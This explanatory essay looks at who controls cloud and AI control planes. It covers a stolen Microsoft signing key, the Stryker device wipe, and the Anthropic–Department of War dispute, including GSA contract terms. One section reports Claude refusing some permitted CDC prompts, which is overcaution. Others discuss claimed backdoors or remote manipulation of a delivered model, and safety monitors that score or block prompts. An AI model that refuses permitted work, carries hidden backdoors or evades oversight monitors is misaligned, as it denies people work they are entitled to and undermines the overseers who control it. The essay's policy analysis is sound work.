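The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, describes how a hacking group linked to China got past the access controls of Microsoft's hosted e-mail service. The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens, the service accepted the key for business and government accounts too, which gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the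 world. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts, and took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. One of the mailboxes belonged to the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs US export controls.

Microsoft contained the theft between June 24 and July 3. It revoked the key and cleared the caches in other systems, where credentials made with the key could still have worked. It fixed the flaw that let a consumer key open business accounts. It also replaced its other signing keys, because it couldn't rule out that the group had them.

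The 2016 key should have been retired in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand and had no alarm for keys that were too old. After manual replacement was linked to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the keys to avoid another outage, so the stolen key still worked two years later.

An attacker with administrator rights can use a control plane to attack the devices it manages. On March 11, 2026, attackers struck Stryker, an American medical technology company, through Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage staff laptops and phones and to erase lost devices remotely. UC Today's *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* explains that the attackers would have needed the rights of an Intune administrator or a global administrator, the role with the widest powers in Microsoft's business services. The attackers claimed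 to have wiped nearly 80,000 devices, according to a BleepingComputer report that Fixed Intel (2026) reproduces. Stryker found no malware, because the wipe command is a normal function of Intune.

ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026) reports that the damage did not spread to Stryker's medical devices, but electronic ordering went down and customers had to order through sales representatives. Revoking a stolen key ends the thief's access, but taking away an administrator's role doesn't restore a device that has already been wiped. Likewise, revoking a stolen role that controls a company's AI agents doesn't undo what the agents have already done.

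### Limiting the damage

After the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for device wipes and for changes to roles, scripts and configurations. Approval for role changes matters as much as approval for wipes, because an attacker who can create a second administrator without approval can then approve their own requests. BleepingComputer's source said the Stryker attackers used a newly created global administrator account. CISA also advises giving each role only the actions and devices it needs for daily work.

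Limiting how fast changes can be made helps against both attackers with stolen access and mistakes. AWS is adding such a limit to its load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, so that a burst of failed health checks can't remove too much capacity at once. A company could cap how many devices one administrator may wipe in an hour, or how many agents may gain new rights in a day, and require a second person's approval to exceed the cap.

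Signing keys are safer inside a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that signs tokens itself and never releases the key. An intruder who controls the connected server may still get false tokens signed, but can't take the key and use it for years. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require these modules for US federal systems with the highest impact rating. They recommend replacing a key after at most 30 days if it serves many customers of a cloud provider, and after three months if it serves only one. Under either limit, a key from 2016 would have been useless in 2023. Software should replace the keys, and the old and new ones should overlap for a while, to reduce the risk of the kind of outage that made Microsoft stop replacing its keys.

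The Cyber Safety Review Board adds that a key should cover as few customers as possible. AWS, for example, gives each user or role separate keys, and each signed request can authorise only one action. The Board admits that hardware modules may not handle the largest volumes of traffic, but argues that providers can still keep keys on isolated systems.

Logs of administrators' actions should be kept where those administrators can't delete them. The State Department discovered the 2023 theft through a log of access to its mailboxes, which Microsoft supplied at the time only with a more expensive licence. The Board wants providers to include such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also wants providers to log every access to a signing key and keep those records for at least two years after the key expires. Microsoft lacked the logs to find out how the group got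 the 2016 key, so it could not be sure that it had fixed the weakness that let the group get it.

A separate location also helps in an ordinary outage. During Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, Google's status page ran on the systems that had failed, and Google took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and received no warning.

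## Who sets the policy and who can cut off access

Requiring a second approver can stop a thief who has stolen an administrator's password, but it cannot stop a company or government from using its own control plane as it intends. Whoever administers the policy can change it, and suppliers of the model, cloud or software can often cut off access. In 2026 the US military and one of its AI suppliers went to court over who should hold these powers.

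### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

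Anthropic had a policy but no technical means of enforcing it. The commercial version of Claude runs behind safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The two bans were promises in a contract, so Anthropic's only remedies were to complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model.

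On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

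The government could enforce its decision through its own systems and cut off the supplier within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks for all staff. The supplier, however, had no way to shut off the models it had already delivered.

### Whether the maker still controls a delivered model

Under Secretary Emil Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. Anthropic presented evidence that a delivered model does not change, that replacing it means training a new one, and that cloud providers and the department test each new model before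 approving it.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policies. But if Michael's account of the meeting is right, a commander who needed an exception would have had to reach a company executive first, which is a real operational burden.

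A model's maker can also set policy through training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a customer can't edit those refusals the way it edits a gateway's rules. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. This gave the government an argument it could still make after losing the backdoor claim.

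### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued under two laws in two courts, and the results differed.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
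| Skipped procedures | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin noted that Michael had told Anthropic "we are very close here" on March 4, a day after the formal designation, and that the government was still discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model. She concluded that nobody in the government really feared sabotage. She held that the department remained free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for its opinions.

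The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

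That reasoning is right that trained behaviour persists, but it applies to every supplier of a trained model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. The majority also pointed out that Anthropic could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That point is less convincing if, as the California record shows, the department tests each replacement before using it.

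America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the broader case for the government. It argues that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it means no harm, and that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war. In a court filing on October 20, 17 former national security officials argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a designation. Both arguments have force, but the first is a stronger case for buying from someone else than for a designation that also binds the military's contractors.

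The designation under FASCSA remains in force, so contractors on covered military work may have to remove Anthropic's products or certify that they don't use them. The California injunction still blocks the other designation, and with it the ban on unrelated business. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

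### What OpenAI's agreement enforces

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War hours after the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but it also published limits that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said the deployment's design would back up the contract. The models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, OpenAI would run and update its own safety classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved.

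Cloud-only hosting puts an enforcement point in the path of each request, which Anthropic did not have for Claude Gov. It can work well against some uses. For example, a drone that loses its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre to decide whether to fire. But a weapon with a good connection can. Cloud-only hosting therefore keeps the model off the weapon itself, but preventing remote control depends on the classifiers and the contract.

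Surveillance is harder to detect because a request to match two lists of phone numbers looks the same whether the numbers belong to a foreign spy ring or to American protesters. A classifier receives only the text, not the warrant. After criticism, OpenAI added wording that barred *intentional* domestic surveillance of US persons. An analyst who collects Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target might still comply. Anthropic had worried about this case, in which a system gathers more information about Americans than its user intended.

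Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company had just lost the work to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. Outsiders have little evidence for testing either view because the system handles classified work. If the classifiers do block requests, OpenAI has more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had, and Michael cited the danger of interruption as a reason for excluding Anthropic. If they never block anything, the limits depend on the contract alone.

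### Federal contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has written standard terms for AI. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require the vendor to retrain the model. The rule therefore targeted usage policies and filters, not trained refusals.

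Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June revision, which narrowed the licence to the purposes in each contract. GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Banned | Prefer US systems | Prefer US systems, with exceptions for open-source parts |
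| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts towards "unbiased AI" | Duty to ensure "unbiased AI" | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

The last row matters most to a company with a usage policy. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) confirms that the clause still overrides a vendor's commercial agreements where the two conflict. A vendor that wants to keep a restriction has to negotiate it into the government's contract, because a restriction in its terms of service may have no effect.

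The clause also lets the government see into the control plane. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a multi-step system must give the government a summary of the steps it records, in a machine-readable audit trail. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that vendors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, and that the government may run its own automated tests, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content". The government decides what counts as ideological, and the March draft did not require it to disclose its tests, so a vendor could lose work over a standard it had never seen.

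### When a vendor cuts off a foreign customer

The US government could replace Anthropic with OpenAI in a day, but a foreign customer that depends on one American company for e-mail, files and sign-in would find it much harder to switch. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled his e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

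Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official" from Microsoft's services. Both accounts can be true, because the court as an institution kept its service while the prosecutor lost his. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators removed the account, and how much choice the court had.

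It was clearer who acted in the case of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. Days later, Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's e-mail and collaboration tools. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had acted without notice on its own reading of EU law, although neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored access by the end of the month and said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Commission.

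Keeping the data in India would not have prevented the cutoff, because Microsoft could block Nayara's sign-ins without reading or moving any files. Multinational vendors also tend to follow the strictest sanctions that apply to any part of their business, so a customer can lose service under the law of a country where neither company is headquartered. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models similarly affected every customer abroad through one letter from Washington.

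### Palantir's case for owning the stack

As a remedy, Palantir sells the customer-run system described earlier, which uses NVIDIA's open models. It argues that an institution should own its data, machines and model weights so that no model maker can withdraw the model or dictate how it is used. The Anthropic dispute strengthened this argument, because an agency with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to negotiate a usage policy or depend on a supplier that a president can suddenly ban.

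The dispute also showed Palantir's commercial interest in making models interchangeable. Palantir has offered Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, so a ban on one model maker would force it to rebuild part of its own product. If models are interchangeable, Palantir can swap them and keep the customer, and its own software is the layer the customer can't easily replace.

Critics call such offers "sovereignty as a service" and argue that a customer that buys independence from a vendor exchanges one dependency for another. An agency that ended its Palantir contract would still own the model weights and the machines, but it would have to rebuild the rules on who may see which data, the links to its other systems and the tools its staff use every day. The disruption would be serious, but less so than if the agency also lost the model, because it could keep running the model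 while it rebuilt the rest.

Before signing, a buyer can test an integrator's claim to sell independence by asking what the buyer could take when leaving. GSA's March draft offers a good measure. It required vendors to let agencies export their data with its structure and relations intact, so that another system could reconstruct them, and it prohibited proprietary formats that create dependence on the vendor. The claim is much stronger if the integrator accepts such terms and demonstrates an export each year.

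### Outside auditors for AI companies

A regulator that doubts an operator's controls can send an inspector. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

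The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. An auditor who starts in January can still do useful work, such as checking whether a company's filters work as it says they do or who can change a policy without a second approval. But without a common standard, six auditors may examine six different things, and the results won't be comparable.

Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. But financial auditors work under licensing rules and legal liability, which a voluntary accord does not create by itself. The government can put pressure on companies by suspending their contracts or requiring export licences. These powers give companies reason to cooperate with the government's auditing plans, but also to be careful about what they let auditors write down.

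### Ways to divide the authority

In all of these relations one side could act alone. Several designs would change that.

| Design | Whom it protects | What it slows | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | A customer whose vendor withdraws | Updates, since the reserve copy must stay current | Microsoft has promised a version to Europe |
| Two-party approval | Each side against the other | Urgent actions | Companies, for their own administrators |
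| Published policy log | Users and the public | Secret orders | Issuers of website certificates |
| Appeal before cut-off | Whoever would lose access | The response to a real attack | US procurement law, with exceptions |

A *trusted third party* holds something that neither side wants the other to control alone, such as a copy of the software. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it ever had to stop service. It also promised to fight any order to stop service in court. The code would help only if the partners had machines, staff and recent practice in running it, so a customer should ask for a rehearsal. For a closed AI model the third party would have to hold the weights, and anyone who stole them could run the model without any checks. A third party can also guard against a conflict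 of interest, which is why CSET wants an independent body to run landmark servers for chips.

*Two-party approval* requires both sides to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. When a company requires it for device wipes, both approvers work for the same employer and want the same outcome. The phone call that Michael described would have applied it between a company and an army, where either side can use delay against the other and a missile defence crew has only seconds to act. The two sides could agree in advance on exceptions or on how to treat an unanswered request. The design doesn't determine whether such a request should count as approval, which would protect the army, or as refusal, which would protect the company's policy.

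A *published policy log* records every change to the rules in a public file that nobody can quietly rewrite. The web already uses public logs for the certificates by which browsers recognise websites. The organisations that issue certificates enter them in these logs, and major browsers reject any that aren't there. An AI provider could do the same for its usage rules and for government orders. When an order has to stay secret, the provider can publish only a fingerprint computed from its text and release the text later. Anyone can then check that the released order is the one the provider received. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg printed it. The final GSA clause has a similar seven-day notice, but it goes to the contracting officer and not the public. A log doesn't prevent a bad rule, but it costs little and lets people object while the rule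 is still in force.

*Appeal before cut-off* gives the affected side notice and a chance to answer before it loses access. FASCSA requires these steps, but the D.C. Circuit treated the department's failure to follow them as harmless, which leaves a company with little remedy if an agency skips them. GSA's June draft added written notice and time to correct a fault before a vendor had to pay for a termination, but the final clause lets the government suspend a system whenever it wants. Nayara had no appeal stage before the cut-off and had to sue after its e-mail stopped.

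The objection to appeals is that a real saboteur could use the notice period to do damage. To prevent this, an emergency order could take effect at once and lapse after a fixed time, say 14 days, unless an independent reviewer confirms it. Hegseth's designation also took effect immediately, but it had no end date, and Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the department that had issued it.
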